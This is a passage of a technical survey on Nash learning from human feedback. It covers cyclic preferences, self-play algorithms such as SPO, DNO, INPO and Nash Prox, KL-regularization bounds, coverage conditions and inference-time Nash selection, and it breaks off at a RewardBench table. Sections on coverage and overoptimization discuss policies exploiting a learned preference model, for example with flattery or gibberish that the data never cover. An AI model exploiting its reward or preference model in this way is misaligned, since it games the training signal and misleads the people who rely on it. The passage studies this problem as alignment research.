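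| Round | A | B | C | Against the latest | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 28% | 29% | 43% | 55.4% | 56.1% |
| 15 | 3% | 55% | 42% | 53.5% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 10% | 76% | 14% | 61.1% | 51.8% |
| 35 | 49% | 30% | 20% | 61.7% | 50.8% |

The policy keeps shifting toward whatever beats its current choice, so it cycles. C becomes more likely first, then B because it beats C, then A because it beats B. After 35 rounds, the latest policy is easier to beat than the initial one, but the average policy is very close to the von Neumann winner, giving A 17% of the time, B 52% and C 32%.

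Running the algorithm longer doesn't help the latest policy. The von Neumann winner π\* ties with all three responses, and it follows from the update that

KL(π\*‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π\*‖π_t) + log Z_t.

The last term is positive unless π_t is already the winner, so the distance grows in every round. It rises from 0.087 to 0.092 in the first round and to 0.097 in the second. Smaller steps slow this growth but can't reverse it.

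*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) argues that the last policy should converge because storing and averaging many language models is resource-intensive. It proves that the last policy converges fast without KL terms, provided some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This condition holds in the A/B/C game, but a language model can produce gibberish that no equilibrium would include.

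Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not language models. SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly when preferences among three options were cyclic, while a reward-based method usually converged to a single option. When they randomly flipped some labels, SPO matched the reward-based method in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. They attribute the worse results to SPO's lack of a learned model to average out the noise.

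### Versions for language models

A language model has too many possible responses to compute a win rate for each, so later methods differ mainly in how they approximate the update and keep it stable.

In *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) turned each round into a regression. DNO collects a large batch of responses, which may include some from a stronger model, and fits the next policy so that its implicit reward matches the responses' win rates against the current policy. In theory, the average policy converges to the von Neumann winner. The practical version replaces win rates with scores from GPT-4, keeps pairs whose scores differ by a wide margin, and trains on them with DPO. This version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

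Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and stress that it doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantees. In their 2024 experiments, Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. But GPT-4o scored the training responses, wrote some of them and judged the final test. When Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring, the gain was 8.4 points instead of 13.6. This could mean that GPT-4o's scores are more accurate, or that its final judgments favor models trained on its own scores. Each configuration was run only once.

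*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to estimate win rates by drawing both responses in each pair from the current policy. Because the opponent's response is a random sample from that policy, a single label for the pair is an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the win rate. The next policy minimizes a squared loss on these labels. INPO also restores the KL penalty toward the reference policy, which stops the policies from circling. The KL divergence between the equilibrium and the last policy shrinks like 1/T, while the duality gap of the average policy shrinks like 1/√T.

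Optimistic mirror descent is designed to improve the slower of these rates. In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), each update uses the last round's win rates to predict the next round's. This amounts to counting the latest win rates twice and subtracting the previous ones, so the policy starts to change direction before it overshoots. In the A/B/C game with a step size of 1, ordinary updates near the equilibrium increase the policy's distance from it by about 2% per round, while optimistic updates reduce that distance by about 2%.

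The average policy's duality gap then shrinks at a rate of 1/T. For three responses and a uniform start, the theorems guarantee a gap of 0.1 in win probability after about 1,760 ordinary rounds or 42 optimistic ones. The proof applies to the game without KL terms. Adding KL terms brings changes in the policy's log-probabilities into the error, and the terms that previously canceled the error no longer do so. The implemented algorithm outputs the last policy, which these two theorems don't cover. The version presented at NeurIPS adds a fast rate for the last policy.

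Most of these proofs treat a policy as a list of probabilities that the learner can adjust freely. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead analyze updates to a model's parameters. They prove that simple self-play converges if the KL penalty is strong enough, and they observed unsteady progress when it was weak. Their remedy, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty that keeps the model close to a slowly moving average of itself. This penalty makes each stage of training easier to solve and extends the theory to weak KL penalties. P3O keeps a similar average of the model but uses it to form the opponent.

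They trained Gemma-3-4B with each method and had the larger Gemma3-27B-IT judge the responses. Nash Prox won 53.4% of its comparisons with Online DPO and 56.3% with Online IPO, another name for the simple self-play method. Online DPO, which assumes a scalar reward, also won 52.8% of its comparisons with Online IPO, so using the right game didn't make up for Online IPO's instability.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, by Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), trains the policy against several of its own past versions, and the average policy's gap shrinks like 1/√T. With Gemma-2-9B as the starting model and GPT-5-mini as the judge, the trained policy scored 52.3% on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts, compared with 48.0% for INPO and 45.0% for the starting model. A second variant gives each player its own reward model. This breaks the symmetry between the players, and Wu and colleagues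 note that the convergence guarantee then no longer holds.

These gains provide little evidence about cyclic preferences. The practical version of DNO gives each response a score, and Wu and colleagues' training labels came from reward models, so neither can produce a cycle among the responses to a prompt. INPO provides a more direct comparison, scoring 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when a preference model compared the training responses and 37.6% when a reward model did. But even this difference may exist because the preference model was more accurate for reasons unrelated to cycles.

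### What changes when the data are fixed

These methods assume a *preference oracle*, a person or model that can compare any two responses on request. DNO requires win rates against the current policy, and INPO requires labels for responses generated by the current policy. Labels on another model's responses can't be substituted because they don't estimate the win rate against the current policy. Wang and colleagues' interface has the same limitation, since it relies on new human comparisons when the plausible reward functions differ on a run, and a fixed dataset can't provide them.

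Online learners also have to find the right responses to ask about. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the regret of standard iterative methods can grow exponentially with η because their policy updates don't explore enough on their own. Its algorithm removes the exponential factor by adding deliberate exploration, which an offline learner can't do.

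The obvious substitute for an oracle is a preference model fitted to the dataset. Swamy and colleagues suggest this for offline data but don't test it, and they list uncertainty in the learned preferences as future work. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents this plug-in method as the protocol for Nash learning from human feedback.

A better solver can't correct errors in the estimates. In the S/T/U example, SPO would move toward always answering T, because one lucky label made that policy look best. The preference model can label any number of new responses, but those labels contain no new information about what people want. The theorems then bound the duality gap under the model's preferences, which may differ from the gap under people's preferences.

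Swamy and colleagues saw a hint of this problem in their reward-based baseline, which normally kept updating its reward model with new comparisons during training. When they froze the reward model partway through, performance consistently declined.

Self-play on a fitted model can still have an offline guarantee. In *Beyond Pessimism*, the KL terms and unilateral coverage limit the effect of estimation errors, and the learner needs only one policy. The reduction works there because the fitted margins, even when inaccurate, change sign when two responses are swapped.

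Pessimism removes that property by using the lowest plausible win rates for the learner and the highest for its opponent. Suppose both players in the S/T/U example start by giving each response a third of the time, and S wins 49.5% of its comparisons with T and 55% with U. If each pair gets its own error bar, with the width that PELHF's threshold allows, the plausible win rates against this policy are:

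| Response | Lowest, for the learner | Highest, for the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| S | 49% | 54% |
| T | 32% | 68% |
| U | 30% | 66% |

The learner's first update favors S, the well-tested response. The opponent's first update favors T and U, because either might always beat the other. The two policies therefore differ after one round, so the argument that the second player is redundant fails.

A pessimistic learner therefore has to train a separate opponent or approximate one, as P3O does with its moving average. Iterative χPO needs only one policy because it leaves the fitted preferences unchanged and uses its penalty to enforce caution.

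## How strong must KL regularization be for the faster rate to help?

The plug-in method with self-play is much easier to run than PELHF, and its error bound shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. But the plug-in bound grows with η³, while PELHF's doesn't depend on η. A weak KL penalty (large η) can therefore cancel the advantage of the faster rate, and the penalties in some language-model experiments are very weak.

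### The two bounds in numbers

Suppose the coverage coefficient is 10 and the log term is 20, which corresponds to about 24 million candidate preference functions and a 5% risk of failure. Ye and colleagues' bound for PELHF is then 4 · √(2 · 20) · √(10/n) = 80/√n. Zhang and colleagues' bound for the plug-in method is 200(η + η³)/n, if the unstated constant in their theorem is 1.

| η | Comparisons for a plug-in bound of 0.1 | Comparisons for a PELHF bound of 0.1 | The plug-in bound is smaller beyond |
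|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 640,000 | 25 comparisons |
| 10 | 2 million | 640,000 | 6.4 million comparisons |
| 100 | 2 billion | 640,000 | 6 trillion comparisons |

For a target of 0.1, the two bounds are equal at η ≈ 6.8. A stricter target favors the plug-in method, but the break-even η grows only as the cube root of 1/target, so tightening the target to 0.01 raises it to only about 14.7.

These figures come from upper bounds, so either method may need less data than they suggest. The plug-in method's figures are also lower than its theorem guarantees, because they assume a constant of 1. The proof by Zhang and colleagues gives a bound of about 43 · (2η + 10η³) · C_uni · log(|𝒢|/δ)/n on one player's shortfall, which raises the 4,000 comparisons at η = 1 to about a million.

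The payoff scales also differ. Ye and colleagues measure win probabilities, while Zhang and colleagues measure margins, which change by twice as much. PELHF would need about 2.6 million comparisons to guarantee a shortfall of 0.1 in margin. With both methods on the margin scale and all constants included, the plug-in method is still ahead at η = 1, but the break-even point drops to about η = 1.4. This comparison is still inexact because the papers define coverage differently, and Ye and colleagues' coefficient can be smaller for the same data.

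### KL weights in experiments

Ye and colleagues describe η as a trade-off between winning comparisons and staying close to the initial model, and note that developers usually choose it by parameter search. The experiments described earlier give some idea of the values this produces:

- Huang and colleagues ran DPO with KL weights of 0.05 and 0.005. These weights apply to rewards, and near an even contest one point of reward is worth about half a point of margin. They therefore correspond to η ≈ 40 and η ≈ 400 in the game with margins.
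- Gupta and colleagues ran P3O with a weight of 10⁻⁵ on a payoff in win probability, which corresponds to η = 50,000.

Even with its constant set to 1, the plug-in bound reaches 0.1 only after about 128 million comparisons at η = 40 and 250 quadrillion at η = 50,000. With the roughly 93,000 comparisons in Huang and colleagues' summarization dataset, the plug-in bound is the smaller of the two only when η is below about 4.9.

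Another clue is how far trained models move from their starting point. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier RLHF run in which the average ratio of a response's new probability to its old one exceeded e^25. That run maximized a reward, so its KL weight isn't directly comparable. But in the game with margins, no response can become more than e^(2η) times as likely, so a change of that size would require η to be at least 12.5.

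A KL weight can also understate how close a model stays to the reference. If training stops early, the model may be much closer to the reference than the equilibrium for its η is. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the learner solves the estimated game exactly or nearly so.

### When the real goal is the unregularized winner

So far, both methods have had the same target, the equilibrium of the game with KL terms. If the developer really wants a von Neumann winner, the penalty adds an error of its own. For any opponent π′, the definition of the payoff J gives

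ℓ(π′, π) = J(π′, π) + (1/η) KL(π′‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term on the right is at most the policy's shortfall in the regularized game, and the last term can only lower the bound. The unregularized shortfall is therefore at most the regularized shortfall plus D/η, where D is the KL divergence of the strongest unregularized opponent from the reference. The duality gap is the sum of both players' shortfalls, so the unregularized gap exceeds the regularized gap by at most 2D/η.

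If the strongest opponent always gives one response, D is log(1/p), where p is that response's probability under the reference. For a response with a probability of 1 in 22,000, D is about 10. With a uniform reference, D is at most the logarithm of the number of responses. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) uses a bound of this kind.

The true bias can be much smaller. In the A/B/C cycle with a uniform reference, D/η is 0.11 at η = 10, but the strongest opponent's margin over the regularized equilibrium is only 0.016. At an exact equilibrium, the softmax formula gives the margin of every response a:

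ℓ(a, π\*) = (1/η) · [log(π\*(a)/π_ref(a)) − KL(π\*‖π_ref)].

The bias thus depends on how much the equilibrium raises the probability of the response it favors most. A response that is very rare under the reference policy doesn't matter if it stays rare under the equilibrium.

For a learned policy, the developer has to balance two errors. Ignoring logarithms and constants, and keeping only the cubic term, their sum is

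η³C/n + D/η.

A larger η raises the first term and lowers the second. The two terms are equal when η = (Dn/C)^(1/4), which makes the total error 2 · D^(3/4) · (C/n)^(1/4). This error shrinks as n^(−1/4), more slowly than PELHF's 1/√n rate, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times.

With the log term restored, C = 10 and D = 10, the sum can't fall to 0.1 until the dataset has about 19 billion comparisons, with η set to about 133. PELHF's bound needs 640,000, because its learner can simply drop the penalty. (Its coverage coefficient then refers to the unregularized winner.)

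This is a limit of the proof, and the method may do better. But it can't do well at every η, since without any penalty it failed in about 10% of datasets in the S/T/U example. It remains open how fast the error grows as the penalty weakens. If the first term were ηC/n instead of η³C/n, the best η would be √(Dn/C) and the total error would be 2√(DC/n), which matches PELHF's rate. In the numerical example, the number of comparisons required would fall from 19 billion to 800,000.

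### Where the cube comes from

The simpler bound for the plug-in policy π̂ is only linear in η. It is η/2 times the square of the largest error in any response's margin against π̂. The dependence on η becomes cubic when the proof replaces errors against π̂, which the data may not cover, with errors against the equilibrium π\*.

Let E be the largest error against π\*, and let M be the largest error on any single pair of responses. The total distance between π̂ and π\* is at most ηE, so moving from one to the other changes the error by at most ηE · M. This gives

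shortfall ≤ (η/2) · (1 + ηM)² · E².

Margins lie between −1 and 1, so M can be as large as 2, and the bound is then cubic in η. But if every estimate is accurate to within 1/η, the bracket is at most 2 and the shortfall is at most 2ηE². The extra factor of η² comes from allowing the preference model to be badly wrong on some pairs.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove a linear bound for any strongly convex penalty, including KL, in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. In their model, each response has a list of known features, and the probability that one response beats another depends on a product of the two lists with an unknown skew-symmetric matrix. Such preferences can be cyclic. For example, with two features, three responses spaced equally around a circle can each beat the next.

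Their argument bounds the learned policy's shortfall without using the softmax formula. The shortfall is at most roughly the estimation error times the policy's distance from its strongest opponent. By strong convexity, the square of that distance is at most a constant times η times the shortfall. Together, these two bounds imply that the shortfall is at most a constant times η times the squared error. When η is very large, a different bound is smaller, and it is proportional to the error and doesn't depend on η.

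However, Lee and colleagues measure the error on responses from the learned policy. They control it by assuming that the available responses vary in every direction of the feature space, and their learner collects new labels as it learns. Their result doesn't remove the cube for an offline learner whose data have only unilateral coverage.

For games with H turns, the guarantee by Chen and colleagues holds only under strong regularization. Its condition requires η to be at most 1/(4H²), or 0.0025 for ten turns, even if we ignore the part that concerns the reference policy. In that range the cubic term is negligible, but any single turn's payoff can also barely change the policy.

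### What lower bounds settle

The lower bounds here are for reward-based learning, with the KL penalty included in the performance measure. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that, in the worst case, any method needs on the order of min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N records to reach a shortfall of ε, where N measures the size of the class of reward functions. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound with an additional factor, the coverage coefficient of the best policy. Once η exceeds about 1/ε, or 10 for a shortfall of 0.1, the smaller term is 1/ε² and no method can keep the fast rate.

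The most complete answer is by Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. They consider S prompts with A possible responses each and data from the reference policy, and let C be the largest density ratio of the best policy. Up to logarithms, the lowest shortfall that any method can guarantee is

- ηSAC/n if η is below √(n/(SAC));
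- √(SAC/n) if η is above it.

With an SAC of 200 and 20,000 records, the change comes at η = 10. The shortfall is of order 0.01 at η = 1 and of order 0.1 for all η ≥ 10. A version of the pessimistic algorithm by Zhao and colleagues achieves both rates.

The worst cases explain the two rates. Under a strong penalty, the best policy gives every response some probability, so the learner has to estimate all the rewards. Suppose many rewards lie above or below 1/2 by about √(A/n), which is too little to detect with n/A records per response. The learner misjudges about half of them, but each mistake adds little loss because the loss is quadratic near the optimum. The total loss is about ηA/n.

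In the hard case under a weak penalty, a third of the responses are equally good and slightly better than the rest. The best policy spreads its probability over that third, so its density ratio is only 3. The learner can't reliably tell which responses are in that third, and it loses about √(A/n), the same order as the difference in reward. Earlier worst cases had a single best response, so adding responses also raised the density ratio, which hid the separate loss from having more responses to choose from.

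These limits also apply to preference games, because some of them encode reward problems. Let each response have a reward between 0 and 1, and let the margin be ℓ(a, b) = r(a) − r(b). The payoff then splits into a separate term for each player, and the duality gap of a policy playing itself is twice its shortfall in the reward problem. Comparisons are no more informative than rewards here, because a learner can simulate a comparison from one yes-or-no reward for each of the two responses. It picks the response with the higher reward as the winner and tosses a fair coin if they tie, which gives a label with exactly the right probability. A method that could solve every preference game with n comparisons could therefore solve these single-prompt reward problems with 2n rewards.

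So at least a factor of η is unavoidable when the penalty is strong, and the 1/√n rate is unavoidable when it is weak. The upper bound for preference games with unilateral coverage has a factor of η³, and none of these results shows whether the extra η² is necessary.

### Part of the goal or a tool

The two rates meet when the shortfall is of order 1/η, so the fast rate helps only once the shortfall is smaller than that. The bound on the bias from the penalty is D/η, which exceeds 1/η whenever D is above 1. Whether the fast rate is useful therefore depends on why the developer uses a penalty.

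Regularization can defensibly be treated as part of the goal. Ye and colleagues point out that labelers may be unrepresentative or make mistakes, and that the KL term keeps the model's responses varied. More data doesn't remove either concern, since a perfect estimate of the labelers' preferences would still contain their mistakes. η then expresses how much the developer trusts those preferences. It stays fixed as the dataset grows, so there is no bias to correct and the 1/n rate eventually gives the better guarantee, although at η = 100 this could take trillions of comparisons.

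In the other reading, regularization is a tool for keeping the policy where the learned preferences are accurate. It becomes less necessary as the data improve, so η should rise. Choosing η by the resulting model's win rate also fits this reading, because a win rate doesn't include the KL penalty.

Some game-solving algorithms use regularization in this way. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) proves that the equilibrium of a game regularized with weight ε is within order ε of equilibrium in the original game, and its learners change that weight over time as they receive new payoffs. An offline learner receives no new data, so it must choose an η that suits its existing data. Even if the error grew only linearly with η, the learner's bound would then shrink like 1/√n, as PELHF's does. The plug-in method would still be far easier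 to compute, but it would not need less data.

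## Can language-model preference data meet the coverage conditions?

The numerical comparisons between PELHF and the plug-in method assumed a coverage coefficient of 10. Ye and colleagues expect the coefficient to be enormous for real language-model preference data, and they think developers are unlikely to learn the optimal policy from a fixed dataset.

### Measured gaps between models

Ye and colleagues cite an average density ratio above e^25, or about 72 billion, in an RLHF run that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. Ye and colleagues also considered a hypothetical case in which Gemma-2B-it is trained on responses from the larger chat model Gemma-7B-it. The average KL divergence between the two models was 456.4 on 15,000 prompts.

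A KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so the average density ratio over a policy's own responses is at least e^KL. For a KL of 456.4, this lower bound is about 10^198. But Ye and colleagues don't say which model's responses they averaged over. If the larger model wrote them, the figure measures how poorly the smaller model covers the larger one, whereas the proposed dataset depends on how well the larger model covers the smaller.

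Both figures are large mainly because responses are long. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The KL divergence between two models is therefore a sum over tokens (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026), so small differences at each token add up. The table assumes responses of 300 tokens.

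| KL per token | Typical change in a token's probability | KL per response | Average density ratio is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3 | 20 |
| 0.083 | 9% | 25 | 72 billion |
| 1.52 | 4.6-fold | 456 | 10^198 |

A model only has to make each of its tokens about 9% more likely to reach e^25.

These measurements date from 2022 to 2024, but newer ones are just as large. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared openly available models on 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes, or roughly 160 words. The last column converts their medians to the units used above.

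| Models compared | Bits per byte | KL per text |
|---|---|---|
| a model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 270 |
| a model and its 8-bit version | 0.44 | 300 |
| two random models of the same type | 0.95 | 640 |
| two random models of any type | 2.2 | 1,480 |

The measurements use texts from the Pile, a large training corpus, rather than preference data. Kishino and colleagues approximate the KL values from how much the log-ratio varies between texts, and this approximation works best for similar models. For a typical fine-tuned model, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 23.

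The second row is a reason for caution about all these figures. Developers store a model's weights in 8 bits to save memory, hoping its answers will stay the same. If that alone produces a KL of 300, a KL that large doesn't mean people would judge the two models' responses differently.

### Covering traits instead of responses

Like D², the coefficient in Ye and colleagues' theorem can be much smaller than the density ratios if the candidate preference functions generalize, so large ratios don't imply a large coefficient.

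Suppose people judge responses only by nine yes-or-no traits, such as whether a response is polite, concise or correct. Each trait appears in half of the responses in the data, independently of the others. If each trait adds a fixed amount to a response's score, and the margin is the difference between two responses' scores, then D² for two responses is twice the number of traits on which they differ. D² therefore never exceeds 18, even if the data policy produces the exact wording of either response only once in 10^100 attempts.

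A bilinear model adds a term for every pair of traits, so being concise can help more against a polite opponent than against a rude one. It also allows cycles. With the same data, D² is at most 50 under this model.

Coverage in these models depends on how often each trait appears. If only 1% of responses had one of the traits, that trait would contribute about 50 to D² in the score model instead of 2. If no response had it, D² would be infinite for any pair that differs on it. This is a serious problem under heavy optimization, because the policy may produce responses with traits that the data lack. For example, a dataset of fluent, sincere answers contains little information about how people would react to gibberish or to a new kind of flattery.

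Lee and colleagues call their version of this requirement feature diversity. C_min measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. They scale the features so that 1/C_min is at least d, the number of features. They consider the assumption plausible because developers can sample from several models or vary how randomly a model answers. Both methods should add variety, but neither ensures that the responses vary in the directions a later policy will exploit. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also uses a feature-level condition for reward-based learning.

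### Ruling out weak opponents

The 2023 bound by Zhang and colleagues offers another reply, because it tolerates poor coverage of clearly bad deviations. Besides the equilibrium, the data only have to cover the *optimistic best response*, which is the deviation with the highest plausible payoff. In their three-move example, the row player wants a high payoff and the column player wants a low one. (The paper states these aims the other way round, but then its equilibrium would not be one.)

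| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Row 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium is Row 1 and Column 1. Suppose the data contain 70 records of each single-player deviation from it, with an error bar of ±1/√70, or about ±0.12. If the true payoff of Row 2 against Column 1, 0.25, lies within its error bar, the highest plausible payoff is at most 0.25 + 2 × 0.12 = 0.49. The row player already gets 0.5, so its optimistic best response is to stay with Row 1. By the same reasoning, the column player stays with Column 1. More records of the deviations are then unnecessary, and the remaining error depends on how well the data cover the equilibrium pair.

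In a preference game, even that error disappears if the winner always gives the same response, W. The learner needs no data to establish that W ties with itself. Once the data show that W wins at least half the time against every alternative, PELHF gives it the highest possible score. With the threshold from the S/T/U example, it takes about 270 comparisons to rule out a response that loses to W 75% of the time, and about 168,000 to rule out one that loses 51% of the time.

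Without generalization, the learner would have to do this separately for every possible response, and an unseen response would always be the optimistic best response. The two replies to Ye and colleagues are therefore much stronger together. In the bilinear model with nine traits, about 13,000 comparisons would rule out every response that loses to W 75% of the time, including ones that never appear in the data.

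### Collecting new comparisons

Ye and colleagues' solution is to keep collecting comparisons during training. Each round of their online algorithm uses two policies, a main player and an *enhancer*. The algorithm fits a preference function to all the labels so far and uses the equilibrium of the estimated game as the main player. The enhancer is the policy whose result against the main player is most uncertain given those labels. It provides the exploration, so the main player doesn't need to be optimistic. People then compare responses from the two policies.

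The guarantee depends on an eluder coefficient instead of a coverage coefficient. The eluder coefficient bounds how often a learner that has fitted the old comparisons can mispredict new ones. If it is 10, with a million candidate functions and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 after 20 rounds of about 3 million comparisons each. With the same total of 59 million comparisons, PELHF's offline bound gives the same shortfall if its coverage coefficient is about 270. The theorem guarantees only that one of the 20 policies is good enough, so the developer has to find it with a validation set.

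The version that Ye and colleagues ran explores much less. Neural preference models have no simple formula for uncertainty, so the enhancer samples four responses from the main policy and keeps the winner of a tournament among them. When preferences follow a reward, picking the best of four gives a policy whose KL divergence from the main policy is at most log 4 − 3/4 ≈ 0.64.

The online method still produced a large improvement. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model won 78% of its comparisons with a model trained on fixed data by IPO, a relative of DPO. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for offline IPO and 9.3% for offline DPO. Coverage may not explain all of this, because the online method also sampled more responses per prompt. The 78% figure also comes from the same preference model that supplied the training labels.

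New labels don't help much if they are collected for the wrong responses. In the game that Nan and colleagues use to prove an exponential lower bound for INPO, with a KL weight of 0.01 on win probabilities (η = 50 in the game with margins), INPO has at least a 50% chance of making no real progress in its first 9 billion comparisons.

The ENPO algorithm pairs responses from earlier policies with responses from an explorer. The explorer is the policy on whose responses the learner's current policy and some alternative could differ most, relative to how much those two differ on the data so far. ENPO also adds a loss term that keeps each new policy close to the last. Round t takes on the order of t³ labels, or about a million in round 100. A second algorithm, BENPO, has to solve the estimated game in every round, but its total shortfall over T rounds grows only like log T.

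For language models, Nan and colleagues replace the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes little compute, and call the result DENPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times with each configuration and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the original model scored 34.8%.

| Setting | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| default | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| steps 8 times as large, KL weight a quarter as large | 30.2% | 58.3% |

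DENPO was better only with the larger steps and weaker penalty. This fits the theory, but the term that keeps successive policies close to each other could also explain it. A reward model supplied the training feedback, so the experiment didn't involve cyclic preferences.

Lee and colleagues' online learner explores more simply. One player uses the estimated equilibrium, while the other samples from a policy with diverse features. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the total shortfall over T rounds is at most the smaller of ηd⁴/C_min and d²√(T/C_min). This avoids the greedy bound's exponential dependence on η, but language models often represent text with d = 4,096 features, which makes d⁴ about 280 trillion. Their second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. When preferences depend on only a few combinations of features, its bound has no explicit powers of d, but it still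 contains 1/C_min², which is at least d², or about 17 million.

### Solving the game among sampled responses

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and choose among its responses each time a user sends a prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* proposes two ways to do this. Best-of-Nash samples N responses from the model, compares every pair with a preference model, computes the equilibrium of the resulting N-by-N game, and samples its answer from that equilibrium. Nash Mirror Descent replaces the exact solution with optimistic self-play among the same N responses, which is faster when N is large.

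The guarantee depends on ε, the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the base model, and on the *universal coverage coefficient* C. C is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response, so it is at least the number of possible responses. It equals the all-policy coefficient when the base model is the data policy. If N is at least 4 log(2/ε) · C, the duality gap in win probability is at most 3εC for Best-of-Nash and 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent.

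With 20 equally likely responses and an error of 0.01, Best-of-Nash would need 424 samples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.6. No method can do much better in the worst case, because the paper proves a lower bound of εC/(2√2) for equally likely responses when ε is small. The best bound for choosing by reward grows only with the square root of a coverage coefficient for one good policy.

The guarantee doesn't apply to a real language model. With the 64 samples used in the experiments and an error of 0.01, the condition on N allows at most three possible responses. The methods still worked in the experiments, and the table gives their win rates against a reference answer on 100 prompts per dataset, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and draws counted as half a win. The last column is for a simpler method, which picks the sampled response with the highest average win rate against the others.

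| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing among 64 responses, and solving the game adds little. In 74% of the samples, the response with the highest average win rate beat all the others, so it was also the equilibrium. With only 100 prompts, the remaining differences could be noise. In a separate test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0%, compared with 41.5% for fine-tuning with Nash-MD.

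These methods inherit the errors of the preference model, and they can't produce a good response that the base model almost never gives. A win rate against one reference answer also doesn't show whether another opponent would beat the policy.

### What a developer could check

If the developer knows which models generated the dataset and can run them, density ratios are easy to compute. A response's log-ratio is the sum of the differences between the two models' log-probabilities for each token. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) computes a model's log-probabilities by running it once over the finished text, then clips each log-ratio to between −50 and 50 for numerical stability. A gap like the one between the Gemma models would be far outside that range.

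The average log-ratio over the learned policy's responses estimates its KL divergence from the data policy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) warn in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is noisy and can be negative, although true KL divergence cannot. They instead calculate the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position and add up the results. This estimate has the same expected value and never has a higher variance. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses the whole distribution of log-ratios rather than the mean, which avoids some of the spurious dependence on length. Both measures require the data policy's probabilities, which are unavailable in some cases, such as when people wrote the responses.

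A sample can also miss the responses that contribute most to the average density ratio. Suppose the learned policy gives some response once in 10,000 times and the data policy gives it once in a trillion, while the two policies otherwise nearly agree. The average density ratio is about 10,000, but a sample of 1,000 responses from the learned policy has a 90% chance of missing that response, which would give an estimate of about 1. The response also adds only 0.002 to the KL divergence, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that KL divergence doesn't bound density ratios.

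To test generalization, a developer could use the features in the preference model's last layer to calculate D² between the learned policy's responses and those of several opponents, such as older versions of the model or policies trained to beat it. High values would identify comparisons that the data barely constrain. Low values are reassuring only if people's preferences depend on those features. Training several preference models and looking for disagreement has a similar weakness, because models with the same starting point and data may make the same mistake.

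Fresh human labels are more informative. With 500 new comparisons between the learned policy and a strong opponent, the standard error of the win rate is about 2 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large error in the preference model's prediction. But this tests only the opponents the developer chose, whereas unilateral coverage concerns every possible opponent.

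## Do preference games resist overoptimization better than reward maximization?

Fresh human labels can reveal that a policy has exploited its preference model, but only after training. Several researchers have suggested that preference games make such exploitation less likely in the first place. Their arguments amount to three separate claims:

- A model that compares two responses directly is more accurate than one that scores each response on its own. Ye and colleagues argue this from benchmark results.
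- An equilibrium is harder to exploit than a maximum. Munos and colleagues point out that the response with the highest fitted reward can change with the data policy, while the equilibrium depends only on people's preferences. Swamy and colleagues add that reward maximizers settle on a single response when preferences are cyclic, and they designed SPO to cope with noisy labels as well.
- Pessimism provides the protection, and a game without it is not much safer than ordinary reward maximization. Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct tests of this claim.

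A developer who believes the first claim should work on the preference model, one who believes the second should switch to self-play, and one who believes the third should train against an adversary.

### Are pairwise models more accurate?

Ye and colleagues' comparison dates from 2024. The full results on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses, also include a smaller checkpoint:

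| Checkpoint | Model type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
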